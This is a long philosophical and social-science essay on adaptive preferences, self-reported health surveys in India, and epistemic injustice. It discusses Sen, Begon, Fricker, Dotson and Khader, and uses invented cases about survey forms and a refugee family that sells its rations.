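Sen's editorial gave no rates of reported illness, but Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, found from government surveys that the pattern had lasted for decades. In 1973–74 villagers in Kerala reported new illnesses at almost twice the national rate. In 2014 Kerala still ranked first, in both villages and towns, and rural Bihar was still near the bottom. Reported illnesses lasted longest in Bihar and similar states, however, and were among the shortest in Kerala. This would fit people in Bihar mentioning an illness only when it drags on, but it would also fit their illnesses lasting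 longer because nobody treats them.

In 2014 the head usually answered the survey questions for the whole household, a weakness that matters for any argument about women. For many women, "self-reported" illness meant illness that a husband or father-in-law had noticed and thought worth mentioning. If the figure for these women is too low, the reason may be the men's perception of the women's health rather than the women's own.

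Survey definitions of illness changed too. In the 1950s interviewers counted people as ill if they had been confined to bed for a day or unable to carry on as normal, a test that a labourer who cannot afford to stop work will seldom meet. Later surveys counted any departure from well-being that the person felt. In towns, reported illness rose from 54 people per thousand in 1995–96 to 118 in 2014. Survey officials guessed that Indians had become more conscious of their health, as Sen's account would predict. Srinivasan and colleagues object that the earlier survey ran for a full year and the later one only from January to June, so the season may explain part of the rise.

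### Testing the reports

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested Sen's explanation in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* They reasoned that if disadvantage prevents people from noticing illness, Indians with the least schooling should report less of it. They used a national family health survey from 1998–99 and national sample surveys from 1995–96 and 2004 to examine four measures: any illness, sickness in the past fifteen days, sickness in the past year, and poor self-rated health.

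On all four measures, people with no schooling reported worse health than people with the most schooling. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the unschooled had about one and a half times the odds of reporting any illness, and two and a half times the odds of reporting sickness in the past fifteen days. The odds are the chance that someone reports an illness divided by the chance that she does not. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of what people in poor countries say about their health.

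Subramanian and colleagues found that unschooled people report more illness than schooled people in the same state. This is compatible with Sen's claim that people in Kerala report more illness than people in Bihar but have less. In an invented example, 20 in every 100 schooled people and 30 in every 100 unschooled people are ill in Kerala, and the figures in Bihar are 40 and 60. If people report four in five illnesses in Kerala and one in five in Bihar, surveys would record 16 and 24 in Kerala, and 8 and 12 in Bihar. The unschooled would report more illness than the schooled in each state, and Kerala would report twice as much illness as Bihar despite having half as much.

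The study does undermine the cruder inference that a person who lacks schooling won't notice that she is ill. These surveys don't support an interviewer who makes a special allowance for unschooled women because he thinks they don't know when they are sick. He could still be right, because the true gap in illness might be wider than the reported gap, but he would need separate evidence of that.

The test is also somewhat circular. Subramanian and colleagues trusted the reports because they showed what most researchers already believed, that disadvantaged people have worse health. According to *In general, how do you feel today?*, researchers in an earlier study found no difference by social position in mothers' reports of their children's diarrhoea, and concluded that such reports were misleading. In both cases, researchers judged poor people's reports by whether they matched the researchers'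 own expectations. If poor children in some district really had no more diarrhoea than others, researchers using this test would not have believed mothers who said so.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran a similar test on the 2014 survey, which covered 333,104 people, and again found that people of lower social status reported more illness. They present this as support for Sen, but his explanation, applied to individuals, would lead us to expect people of lower status to report less illness.

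Money seems to work differently from schooling. Srinivasan and colleagues summarise a study of the 1995–96 survey in which people in Kerala's highest spending group were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than those in the lowest. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes the same tendency for India as a whole, although the poor die younger. People who can afford a doctor may report more illness because they have been given a diagnosis. Verma and Dash (2021) found that reported illness was concentrated among the rich from 2004 to 2017–18, and untreated illness among the poor. The second finding fits badly with the idea that poor people have stopped noticing their illnesses, because those who reported an untreated illness knew they were ill and told the interviewer.

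To measure how much illness people miss, researchers have to examine the same people they question. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared survey answers about high blood pressure and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the answers substantially understated both. This supports Sen's view that much disease goes unnoticed, but it does not show that deprivation dulls people's perception, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms in rich people either. Most earlier comparisons used data from rich countries and also found significant gaps. However, Onur and Velamuri note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality fairly well. People thus judge some aspects of their health well and others poorly, and medical testing can show which.

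### Satisfaction and choices

These studies were all about illness, and a person's failure to detect her own blood pressure doesn't show whether she has grown used to poverty. There is less evidence about that. Robeyns cites David Clark, who reviewed the research in development studies in 2009 and found only limited support for the view that poor people's satisfaction adapts to their circumstances. The economists Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi used surveys that followed people in Germany for more than two decades, and found that life satisfaction fell when people became poor and did not recover while they stayed poor. But these people had been better off before, and Sen was thinking mainly of people who had not. Studying people who become poor can't establish what happens to people born poor.

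Tania Burchardt, whose work Robeyns also describes, studied the choices of a large group of British people born in 1970. Among those who could stay in full-time education at sixteen, earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. Burchardt thought that such a systematic pattern was unjust. She did not show that the teenagers who left were wrong about what they wanted. Many may have wanted to leave, in which case the injustice would lie in how they came to want it.

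Disabled people often rate their lives as highly as other people do, or higher, which researchers call the "disability paradox". The ratings look like adaptation if one assumes that disability makes life worse. Without that assumption there is no paradox, and the ratings are evidence that it is false. Choosing between these readings requires evidence about how the person lives, beyond a satisfaction score.

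### Two ways a preference can mislead

In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Jessica Begon handles such cases by asking what the outsider wants to learn from a preference. She argues that a preference can be a bad guide to what is good for the person who has it without being a bad guide to what society owes her, and vice versa, and that writers on adaptive preferences have conflated the two problems.

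According to Begon, a preference misleads about a person's own good when it depends on a cause that has to stay hidden from that person, an idea she takes from the philosopher Ben Colburn. Suppose a woman gave up her dream of becoming a scientist because a sexist teacher quietly undermined her. She does not share his opinion of women, so if she discovered his influence, she would have to find another reason for her choice or abandon that choice. Begon calls such preferences irrational. She thinks nearly everyone has some, and that most are no business of the state.

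A preference can be entirely rational and still be a misleading guide to what justice requires. Begon describes a disabled person who decides against university because universities do not accommodate people like him, though he would go if they did. Another disabled person, after meeting prejudice from employers, decides that paid work matters less than friends and hobbies. Both know why they made their decisions, and anyone advising them on what to do now should take them at their word. But a minister should not cite the first decision as evidence that disabled people have no use for degrees, or say that the man freely chose to do without one.

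Begon's argument concerns two ways that many theories of justice use preferences. Preferences help determine which opportunities a society should provide and whether someone who goes without does so voluntarily, as in fasting rather than starving. Begon argues that a preference cannot serve either purpose if people formed it by learning to live without an opportunity that society withheld. Jayamma's decision to keep carrying bricks and not waste her anger may have been the best available guide to what she should do the next morning, but it did not show what the kiln should have paid her.

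For these cases, Begon has a good answer to Khader's complaint about definitions based on lack of autonomy. Begon says that all adaptive preferences lack autonomy, but that in cases like the student's the fault lies in the options. This diagnosis doesn't contradict what he says about himself, and the best evidence for it is his remark that he would go to an accessible university.

Begon's remaining case is more difficult. A woman may have absorbed the idea that higher education is "not for people like me" so thoroughly that it fits everything else she believes. Begon counts her preference not to pursue it as rational, because the preference has no hidden cause that she would reject if she knew of it. But Begon also says that the woman's values are distorted and that more options will probably not be enough, so she may need to learn to see herself as someone who could use them. It is difficult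 to tell her this without questioning her judgement, even if one adds that she reasoned correctly from a false picture of herself. Begon accepts that people may feel insulted.

How often this happens is an open question in psychology. *Adaptive preferences versus internalization in deprivation* (2024) contrasts the capability approach, which assumes that deprived people can fully take on the outlook their circumstances impose, with self-determination theory, a theory of human motivation which holds that they cannot. If self-determination theory is right, a patient listener should be able to find some remaining discontent. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes proposes a similar test, suspecting a preference only when it clashes with the rest of the person's life, for example when it comes with fear or anxiety. Begon replies that everyday sexism may produce no such clash, and that people are often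 anxious about things they really want. Her objection is fair, but outsiders who drop Barnes's test need another way to tell when they are wrong.

### Whether the doubt is prejudiced

Sometimes there is little reason to trust what a speaker says. If a man who has never had his blood pressure taken says it is normal, his statement is almost no evidence, because he would say so whether it was or not. This is as true of a bank manager as of a bricklayer, so a doctor who measures both men's blood pressure has not shown prejudice against either.

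Defenders can say the same about contentment. How satisfied people feel depends partly on what they are used to, and Sen's argument applies to the rich as well. A man who is miserable because he had to sell his yacht has no claim on public funds, even if his misery is sincere. An outsider who refuses to treat his complaint or Jayamma's silence as settling what is fair discounts both for a reason that would apply to anyone. Prejudice about identity plays no part in that judgement, so on Fricker's account the outsider has done neither of them a testimonial injustice.

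Researchers can build this even-handedness into a survey. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a proposal to use vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose health every respondent rates. If a villager in Bihar rates an imaginary man as healthy and a villager in Kerala rates the same man as ill, the researcher learns how each uses the scale and can read their answers about themselves accordingly. The correction then comes from respondents' own answers and requires no theory about the effects of poverty.

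Critics can accept that anyone's preferences may be distorted and still object to whose preferences get doubted in practice. Only people who have suffered deprivation or oppression count as having adaptive preferences, so someone from a comfortable background who risks his life in extreme sports does not qualify. Begon thinks everybody adapts irrationally to something, but she accepts that oppressed people are more likely to have preferences that mislead about justice. Saying that anyone's preferences could be distorted will not protect oppressed people from suspicion if theirs are the only ones examined.

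Among Burchardt's teenagers, background influenced those who stayed in education as well as those who left. If a lawyer's son stayed on because everyone he knew did, his circumstances shaped his preference too, yet nobody would ask him whether it was really his. Defenders of this difference in treatment point out that his preference did not leave him poor. That is a good reason to spend public money on the girl who left, but it is no reason to think her account of why she left is less accurate than his account of why he stayed.

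Sen also questions the Indian states' reports of illness in only one direction, taking Kerala's to be near the truth and Bihar's to fall short of it. The study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues summarise raised another possibility, that easy access to doctors and hospitals might create artificial differences in reported illness. But Sen's doubt about Bihar's reports had a basis other than the poverty of the people who gave them, because people there died younger.

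Someone who doubts a poor woman's contentment rarely has evidence comparable to a death rate. He may have good evidence that her wage is unfair or that her village needs a clinic, and if he does, he does not need to doubt her. A government could have made the kiln pay women and men at the same rate, and train both, without forming any opinion about Jayamma's state of mind.

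## When people's reasons do not fit the concepts outsiders use

A government can equalise pay at a brick kiln without asking the workers what they think, but officials who decide individual claims usually have to ask. They may ask why a woman left her job, or why her children eat so few vegetables, and what they write down affects the help she gets. Even if she answers honestly and the official believes her, he may record the wrong reason because they share no concept that would convey the right one. Hermeneutical injustice often takes this form. Writers on deprivation disagree about whether the woman or the official lacks the concept. An outsider can help by offering her the concept if she lacks it, but if the official lacks it, he is the one who needs to learn.

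### Concepts a deprived person may lack

If Nussbaum was right that Jayamma had no idea of herself as a person with rights, Jayamma could dislike her wage but could not think of it as a wrong done to her. The idea of a right might do for her what the phrase "sexual harassment" did for Carmita Wood. Consciousness-raising, in which people compare their experiences and work out what to call them, would then repair an injustice. Questioning her acceptance of the wage would be part of that repair, because it would let her try out the idea of a right.

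The comparison with Wood has a weakness, because Wood could tell that she was missing something. According to Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance* (2016), she found the professor's behaviour upsetting, intimidating and confusing, but knew that none of these words quite captured it. In Jayamma's case, Nussbaum was the one who thought something was missing. Jayamma's silence also fits Baber's explanation that she understood her position and saw no use in complaining.

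The women who met to discuss Carmita Wood's case also came up with the phrase "sexual harassment" themselves. Outside programmes may introduce useful concepts, as BRAC did when it told women in Bangladesh about their rights to rations, but they may also introduce worse concepts than the ones people already have. Fricker takes an example from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who wrote about growing up in post-war Britain as the children of Caribbean immigrants. White Britons thought about immigration in terms of accepting or rejecting the newcomers. The immigrants already thought of themselves as British citizens, so they did not see acceptance as something Britain could grant or refuse. A well-meaning social worker who held meetings to help them talk about feeling rejected would have offered them a poorer concept than their own, and might have taken their puzzlement as evidence that they needed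 it.

Falbo, in *Hermeneutical Injustice*, argues that a theory about missing concepts is incomplete because existing concepts can also distort an experience. Lemay (2020), in *Erreur de diagnostic*, applies a similar worry to adaptive preferences. Lemay takes seriously the work of the anthropologist Saba Mahmood, who studied Muslim women's piety and rejected a common definition of agency as the capacity to reflect on one's values and act on them. If Mahmood is right, outsiders who use this definition can misdescribe women even when they credit them with agency. Lemay still thinks that a weak form of universalism can keep the idea of adaptive preference without imperialism.

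### Concepts a listener may lack

The mother in Fricker's example, who has no working refrigerator, understands her own life, and other mothers in her position would understand it too. It is not obvious what her doctor fails to grasp, since he knows what refrigerators and vegetables are.

According to Clanchy's (2026) *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping*, a person suffers a hermeneutical injustice when she needs someone else to understand something about her but cannot make him understand it because the concepts they both know fit it badly, at least partly due to her group's exclusion from forming concepts. Following the philosopher Rachel Fraser, Clanchy judges how well a concept fits by what the listener is likely to infer from it. If Wood had told the claims officer that the professor flirted with her excessively, the officer would have understood every word but probably would not have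 concluded that the professor had seriously wronged her. Similarly, the doctor hears "I can't manage fresh vegetables" and infers that the mother plans badly. He does not infer that, with a broken refrigerator and changing shifts, she would waste money she needs for food by buying vegetables.

On this definition the gap is between two particular people, so a woman's neighbour can understand her when her doctor does not. Medina (2012), in *Hermeneutical Injustice and Polyphonic Contextualism*, similarly holds that attributing such gaps to a whole society misdescribes them.

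Fricker distinguishes listeners who lack a concept from those who lack a fact. Post-war British films left out the African and Caribbean soldiers who had fought in the Second World War, and many white Britons forgot about them. These Britons had the concepts they needed and lacked only the knowledge. If the doctor says he didn't know the refrigerator was broken and changes his advice, he also lacked a fact. But if the mother has told him about it at three appointments and he still thinks she is disorganised, the obstacle must be a missing concept or a prejudice.

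A case from development work is harder to classify. *Epistemic injustice in Climate Adaptation* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) describes grazing restrictions in Lesotho, Botswana and South Africa that were meant to stop soil degradation. The restrictions did not take account of the ways people already managed the land. They weakened the local institutions that did this work, and the soil degraded further. Byskov and Hyams count the exclusion of such knowledge as an epistemic injustice when it meets certain conditions, including that it disadvantages people and rests on prejudice. The planners evidently had the concept of managing grazing, since they were trying to do it themselves. But they seem not to have known that others were already doing it, which they could have learned by asking. If they did not ask because of prejudice, the wrong was pre-emptive testimonial injustice.

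When listeners lack the concepts to understand a speaker, the speaker can eventually come to lack them too. In her interview with ATD Fourth World, Fricker says that a mother whose neighbours understand her experiences can stay confident in her own understanding of her life, even if officials don't share it. A mother without such neighbours may lose a firm sense of who she is. An interviewer who met her after some years of this might correctly report that she could not explain her own choices, but would be wrong to attribute this to a lack of ability.

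### Concepts that listeners refuse

Several philosophers have objected that Fricker's theory pays too little attention to concepts that marginalised groups already have. Goetze (2018), in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, calls a group's production of its own interpretive tools hermeneutical dissent. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, notes that concepts often develop inside a community first and reach outsiders late or never. Davis calls a group epistemically marginalised when its concepts are systematically the least likely to spread. Fricker replies that her account always allowed for this. She places Wood at one end of a range of cases and, in the middle, groups whose members understand one another perfectly well but cannot make outsiders understand them.

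The more serious disagreement is about blame. Fricker thinks hearers in cases of hermeneutical injustice are normally not at fault, because nobody can use a concept they have never encountered. Pohlhaus (2012), in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, describes hearers who are at fault. People in dominant positions show what she calls wilful hermeneutical ignorance when they refuse to acknowledge concepts and other tools of understanding that marginalised people have developed from their own experience. She arrives at the idea by examining what Fricker's analysis of the Tom Robinson trial leaves out.

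Dotson calls the resulting wrong contributory injustice. Clanchy defines it in nearly the same way as hermeneutical injustice, except for its cause. The speaker's marginalised group shares a concept that fits her experience, but she cannot make the listener understand her because he deliberately refuses to learn that concept or to use it as she does.

Suppose the women of a settlement speak of "paying the road", meaning the fares and bribes that use up most of a day's wage before they reach work. An official who has never heard the phrase writes that a claimant is unwilling to travel. His mistake is understandable, but she may still suffer a hermeneutical injustice if women like her have had no say in the concepts his office uses. A second official has had the phrase explained to him several times, but he dismisses it as whining and writes the same thing. He has committed a contributory injustice.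 A glossary would help the first official but not the second, who already knows what the phrase means.

An overworked clerk with a few minutes for each claimant will seldom meet the standard of deliberate refusal. An agency comes closer if its caseworkers have told it for years that its categories do not fit and it has changed nothing. Fricker accepts that a hearer who resists a concept out of self-interest is blameworthy, but says he is responsible only for his own part, because the wider injustice is structural and has no individual perpetrator.

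Concepts may also fail to spread because the people who hold them keep them private. Fricker quotes the writer Alice Walker on her childhood in the segregated American South, where black parents taught their children that white people were "very stunted" and talked about them as if they were the weather. Explaining this to white people would have been pointless or dangerous. Marginalised people may have good reason to keep an idea to themselves, and outsiders who do not know of it have not always rejected it.

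### Forms and questionnaires

Wood needed the claims officer to understand her because he could refuse her benefits. Clanchy calls this hermeneutical gatekeeping, which occurs when an institution controls something people need and provides it only if they first make some fact about themselves intelligible. The phrase "sexual harassment" came too late to help Wood get the benefits. Clanchy suggests that such demands for explanation often express a refusal to trust people who say they need help.

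Written forms make the problem worse because they leave no room for follow-up questions. Fricker takes an example from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a religious fanatic stalks Joe, an educated middle-class man. Joe can explain his situation to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. Fricker counts this as an incidental injustice because Joe's group generally has enough influence over shared concepts. Such a failure can happen to anyone, and it suggests a systematic problem only if it keeps happening to the same people.

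When people learn which answers a form accepts, the mismatch between their reasons and its categories becomes harder to see. Fricker's French interviewers described studies of poor people, including migrants, whom officials constantly require to tell their stories. Under that pressure the stories turn into standard scripts, and the people who tell them can come to feel detached from their own lives. Fricker agreed that this can produce epistemic injustice. It can also mislead an agency that checks its categories by counting how many applicants tick "other". If the number falls every year, the agency may conclude that the categories have improved, when applicants have only learned what to say.

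Washington (2022), in *Survived & Coerced*, finds what she calls knowledge coercion in the American child-welfare system, including at emergency hearings on removing children. A parent who hopes to keep a child has a strong reason to accept the agency's description of the home. If she would accept the description whether or not it was accurate, her agreement is not evidence of its accuracy, however sincere she sounds.

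Clanchy recommends that institutions attach fewer such conditions, or that people find ways to get what they need elsewhere. If a school gives every child lunch, for example, a mother does not have to explain what is in her refrigerator. Clanchy offers this partly as a reply to David Ludwig, who worries that attention to epistemic injustice distracts from poverty, because the powerful give up less by granting recognition than by giving money. The reply works well for school lunches but less well for unusual needs, such as an expensive treatment, because an agency can seldom provide one to everyone and will have to ask who needs it.

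### Testimonial smothering

Some people could explain their reasons but decide not to. Dotson calls this testimonial smothering. In her definition, quoted in Warman's *Testimonial Smothering and Domestic Violence Disclosure in Clinical Contexts*, a speaker limits her own testimony to what her audience has shown it can handle. Dotson distinguishes this from quieting, in which a hearer fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows anything.

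In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), Dotson describes three circumstances in which speakers typically withhold testimony. First, the audience could easily misunderstand the testimony, and the misunderstanding could do harm. Second, the audience has shown the speaker that it is not competent to hear such things. Third, this incompetence comes, or seems to come, from a harmful ignorance that goes with the audience's social position. Dotson's example is an African American woman who says nothing about violence at home because white listeners may take it as confirming what they already believe about black men. Dotson attributes the failure in such exchanges to the hearers, because speakers depend on hearers to understand them and these hearers do not.

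Warman applies the idea to patients whose partners abuse them. In the studies Warman cites, most of these women would not raise the subject with a doctor, though many would prefer the doctor to ask. Many who had told health workers about the abuse had met disbelief, blame or criticism. Some health bodies recommend that doctors screen patients with a short set of questions. Screening should help a woman who was waiting for someone to ask, but a woman whose last doctor blamed her has learned that an honest answer may bring blame.

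Dotson's second circumstance may be too strict. Warman, drawing on unpublished work by the philosopher Beecroft, argues that a speaker can reasonably expect incompetence from a hearer who has not yet shown any. This matters for surveys in poor places, where the interviewer is often a stranger who arrives in the agency's car and has had no time to show competence or incompetence. Warman also suggests that the risks should include what hearers may do, as well as what they may come to believe. The mother in Fricker's example faces such a risk because a social worker who hears about the refrigerator may decide that she is negligent.

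Joly Chock and Matheson, in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, describe smothering differently, as a kind of paternalism in which the speaker interferes with the hearer's inquiry for the hearer's benefit, without asking. That may be true of someone who spares a friend a painful story, but it poorly describes a claimant protecting her children or her income.

In an invented survey, smothering and a badly designed form mislead both people who believe the answers and people who doubt them. A factory offers jobs in a village, and 100 women turn them down. Of these, 40 prefer the work they do at home, 35 have nobody to look after a child during shifts, and 25 have heard that the foreman molests workers. The form has boxes for "prefers work at home", "wages too low" and "other". Thirty of the women without childcare say that they have to be at home, and the interviewer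 ticks the first box. Twenty of the women who fear the foreman tell the interviewer, a stranger, that they would rather stay at home. The remaining five women in each of these two groups are recorded under "other", and the report lists 90 women as preferring work at home.

An official may take the report at face value and conclude that the village does not want jobs, or may believe in adaptive preferences and conclude that 90 women have absorbed the idea that their place is in the house. Either conclusion would be wrong about 50 of the women. If the agency adds a box for childcare, the number who seem to prefer work at home falls to 60, but 20 of those women fear the foreman, and the agency may still know nothing about him.

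### Observations that could decide between the readings

The first thing to look for is what people say to one another. If women in a village talk freely at the well about a foreman but never mention him to an interviewer, they do not lack the concept, and their answers to her reflect what they expect her to do with the information. Agarwal's fieldworkers found something similar when women complained to them about matters they kept from their husbands.

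A survey team could go further by randomly assigning women to one of two interviewers, only one of whom mentions that she has trouble finding childcare herself. If women give this interviewer reasons that they withhold from the other, they were smothering their testimony. If they give both the same reasons and the second interviewer records them wrongly, the gap lies with her or her form. If they tell both only "that is how things are", and say nothing more among themselves, it becomes more plausible that they lack a concept. It is still not certain. Lobo argues that people can resist the dominant interpretation of their experience before they have another to replace it. Researchers should therefore also watch for conduct that does not fit acceptance, such as hiding rice at a neighbour's house.

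Questions about events can also reveal whether someone applies a concept to her own life. In a Scottish survey that Warman cites, 80 per cent of trans respondents reported violent or abusive treatment by a partner, but only 60 per cent recognised it as domestic abuse. This is some evidence that a speaker's concepts can fall short even when the relevant phrase is well known, as "domestic abuse" was in Scotland. The wording of a question can also matter, since a survey that asked only about "domestic abuse" would probably have missed some of these people.

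An outsider who offers a missing concept should expect the kind of recognition that the women around Wood had when the phrase made sense of things that had troubled several of them separately. Agreement during the session is weak evidence that the concept fits, because participants may be telling the trainer what the trainer wants to hear. It is better evidence if they use the idea with neighbours after the programme has left, or apply it to something the trainer never mentioned. It also helps if they have turned down some of the other ideas on offer, because if they accept every concept, their acceptance of any one is little evidence that it fits.

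## Questioning preferences by deliberating with the people who hold them

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks an outsider can question someone's preference without discounting her word if they work out together whether anything is wrong with it. She calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. Perfectionists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Khader asks outsiders to deliberate with people from many cultures about what those things are, and with each person about whether she lacks them and what would help. She accepts Sen's point that people can settle for too little, and also Agarwal's point that outsiders often mistakenly think people have settled.

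### Khader's definition

Khader set out her definition in a 2011 book, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* quotes and criticises. An adaptive preference meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
3. "We believe people might be persuaded to transform" it if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

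Khader does not claim in her second condition that bad conditions caused the preference, because that would make people look like mere victims of their circumstances. Her wording also means that practitioners do not have to explain what deprivation has done to anyone's mind. The researcher who hears contentment and writes "lowered expectations" goes wrong by attempting that explanation.

The third condition concerns what the person herself would come to want, so what she says bears directly on whether she meets it. In her later wording of the condition, in her chapter in Drydyk and Keleher, Khader says that the person would reverse the preference on exposure to improved conditions. If a woman gets a real chance of something better, thinks it over and keeps her old preference, then on this wording her preference is not adaptive. The earlier wording protects her less, because an outsider can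 go on believing that she might yet be persuaded, as almost anyone might be persuaded of almost anything.

The idea of flourishing in the first condition is deliberately minimal and vague. It covers only basic goods and rests on few disputed premises, so people of different faiths can accept it for their own reasons. It might include having enough to eat, for instance, without specifying what to eat or with whom. People from different cultures have to arrive at it by deliberating with one another. Khader compares it to the values behind human rights, which remain controversial but, she says, no longer belong to any one culture.

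Because the list is vague, an outsider can identify what is wrong with a preference without knowing what should replace it. Khader's example is severe female genital cutting, which some communities might end by creating new coming-of-age rituals rather than by having none. The drawback is that people can agree on the list and still disagree about whether a given life falls short of it.

A practitioner can only suspect that a preference is adaptive until the person who holds it has given her own account. Khader writes of "suspected" adaptive preferences and wants the people who seem to have them to help diagnose them and decide what to do. She thinks practitioners can hardly learn enough about someone's situation without that person's account of it. She also suggests starting from the assumption that people do not usually desire what is bad for them. A speaker has the least authority when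 she says that something is good for her, but Khader's assumption gives her claim some credit even then, so the practitioner needs evidence to reject it.

### Three errors

Khader warns practitioners against three errors, the first of which is psychologising the structural, or treating a limit in someone's circumstances as a defect in her. Seeing someone choose between two bad options shows a practitioner how that person ranks them, but not how she would rank a good one.

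The second mistake is to overlook an imposed trade-off. Khader gives the example of a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband although he may infect her with HIV. Refusing would anger him, and she might lose her income and her physical safety. An outsider who misses this may conclude that she doesn't value her health or cannot stand up for herself. According to Khader, the outsider has treated flourishing as a single quantity, when it consists of separate goods that can conflict.

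The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this example odd, since the woman seems to be protecting the same good on both sides of the trade-off, risking death from HIV later to avoid starvation or assault now. That is a fair point, but a practitioner who gives her a leaflet about HIV will still have missed the reason for her choice. The first two errors also overlap considerably in practice, because a person's circumstances usually impose the trade-off.

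The third error is to mistake difference for deprivation, by failing to see that people may flourish in an unfamiliar way of life. A practitioner can make any of these errors out of ignorance rather than prejudice, so they need not be testimonial injustices in Fricker's sense. They come closer when the woman has explained her trade-off and the practitioner still records her as having low self-esteem.

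### A household that sells its rations

In a hypothetical case, an aid agency gives a refugee family of five 50 kilograms of wheat flour a month, with some beans and oil. A nutrition officer learns that the family sells 20 kilograms of the flour in the camp market. She can reasonably suspect that the family is eating too little, since the agency calculated the ration as a minimum and conditions in the camp are plainly bad. But she has no grounds yet for an opinion about why they sell the flour, so she should not write that the family "does not prioritise nutrition".

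An aid worker who learns that a family is selling its rations has to ask what the money buys, who decided to sell, and whether anyone eats less as a result. She should ask the adults separately. If selling rations breaks the agency's rules, she must first be able to promise that the family won't lose its ration card for answering honestly. Otherwise, they have a strong reason to tell her whatever sounds best.

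Suppose the mother says that they sell the flour for 60 shillings a kilo and buy sorghum, which they grew up eating, for 30. The 20 kilos of flour bring in 1,200 shillings, and they spend 900 on 30 kilos of sorghum and the rest on soap. The officer can check the prices in the market. Sorghum has only slightly less energy per kilo than wheat flour, so the family is eating more than the agency planned. The sale is consistent with flourishing, and the officer should drop her suspicion, which came from mistaking an unfamiliar diet for a poor one. She might also ask the agency why it hands out wheat.

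Suppose instead that the family sells the flour to buy firewood, because men have attacked women who went to collect it outside the camp. The family does go short of food, but it could not cook the flour without the wood. The officer should conclude that the family was forced into this trade-off and try to get them fuel instead of offering a class on nutrition, which would waste their time.

It is less clear whether the officer should also describe the family's preference as adaptive. Their choice seems to fit Khader's definition, since it leaves them hungry, they made it in bad conditions, and they would reverse it if they had fuel. Jenson would not apply the term to forced trade-offs like this. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews similarly asks why such preferences should be called adaptive when nothing is wrong with them and people are simply making choices under bad conditions.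 Khader accepts that a choice of this kind can be rational, and says that practitioners should then change only the conditions. But her critics have the stronger argument here, because in that case the label would not change what the officer does, and it may lead a colleague who reads the file to think less of the mother's judgement.

A third possible answer is that girls need less food than boys, so the family sells part of the girls' share to pay the son's school fees. The mother says the same when her husband is out. This gives the officer a specific claim to question. She can show the mother her younger daughter's weight on a growth chart. If the mother then changes the portions, she had lacked information. If the mother doesn't change them, the officer can ask whether the fees are the real constraint, and whether she would stop selling the food if the school waived them.

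If the school waives the fees and the mother keeps selling the girls' food because she thinks girls deserve less, the officer has reason to suspect what Khader calls a selective distortion of value. Khader rejects the idea that people in this position generally fail to want what is good for them. The same mother may bargain hard in the market and argue with officials about her own registration, and an officer who notices this can ask why she thinks she is entitled to a fair hearing but her daughter is not entitled to enough food. If the mother thinks about it and comes to reject the preference, the officer may conclude that it is adaptive. If the mother defends it, the officer has not confirmed the diagnosis, but the girl still needs to be fed, whatever anyone thinks of her mother's preferences.

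Finally, the family may say only that they have enough. The officer can then weigh the children and look at the market, but she has learned nothing about anyone's reasons, so her suspicion is still unconfirmed.

### Beliefs, choices, desires and values

The mother's remark about girls might express a belief about nutrition or a view about what girls deserve, and the officer needs to respond differently to each. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (*Hypatia*, 2020) broadly supports Khader's approach and builds this distinction into it. It proposes replacing the word "preferences" with "beliefs", "choices", "desires" and "values".

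The camp example shows how the four differ. The idea that girls need less food is a belief, which evidence can correct. Selling flour to buy firewood is a choice, and better options would change it. A desire, such as a craving for the bread the family used to eat, may fade or return without anyone having a view about it. But suppose the family sells its flour to pay into a burial society, because it holds that the living must bury their dead properly whatever it costs. That is a value, and the article argues that adaptive values are the most dangerous for outsiders to interfere with. People's values are central to their sense of who they are and what gives their lives meaning, so trying to change them is likely to cause inner conflict, distress and a reduced ability to act.

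Some values pose a further problem for Khader, because her safeguard is deliberation. Moral psychologists call a value sacred when a community treats it as infinitely important, so its members refuse to compare it with anything else. Deliberating about such a value already violates it. If the officer asks the family how many kilos of flour a proper burial is worth, she may do harm even if she asks politely and listens carefully. The article doesn't rule out intervention in such cases, but it argues that practitioners should count this damage when deciding whether and how to intervene. The officer might leave the value alone and get the family more food, so that it no longer has to choose between eating and paying the burial society.

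Separating these states also limits how much of a person's account an outsider needs to doubt. If the officer disputes only what the mother believes about children's nutrition, she can accept everything the mother says about what she wants and why. But the officer decides which state each statement expresses. She may hear "girls eat less" as a belief because beliefs are the easiest to correct, when the mother was only describing what happens at home.

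### Putting autonomy back into the definition

Terlazzo thinks Khader's account is otherwise excellent but argues that its perfectionism undermines it. As in her objection to Nussbaum's list, she distinguishes primary recognition respect, which leaves people free to live by their own convictions, from secondary recognition respect, which also grants value to preferences that conflict with the list of basic goods. Khader can show the first, since she thinks that promoting flourishing is compatible with a ban on coercion. She has more trouble showing the second because, although deliberation can make her list less parochial, some people will sincerely reject something on any list.

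Terlazzo's alternative, as Khader describes it in Drydyk and Keleher, treats a person as autonomous only if she has certain options, regardless of which one she chooses. A family that sells flour because it has no fuel lacks autonomy in that choice, but a family with enough fuel and food that sells some of its flour to pay for a burial has autonomy, even if the officer thinks the burial is too expensive. The officer has to judge what options people in the camp have, but doesn't need to ask how deeply anyone has reflected.

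The drawback is the word "autonomy". An essay in The Philosopher warns that it invites the conclusion that poor women are bad judges of their own affairs. Terlazzo's theory does not support that conclusion, but a camp manager who reads "non-autonomous" in a family's file is unlikely to know this.

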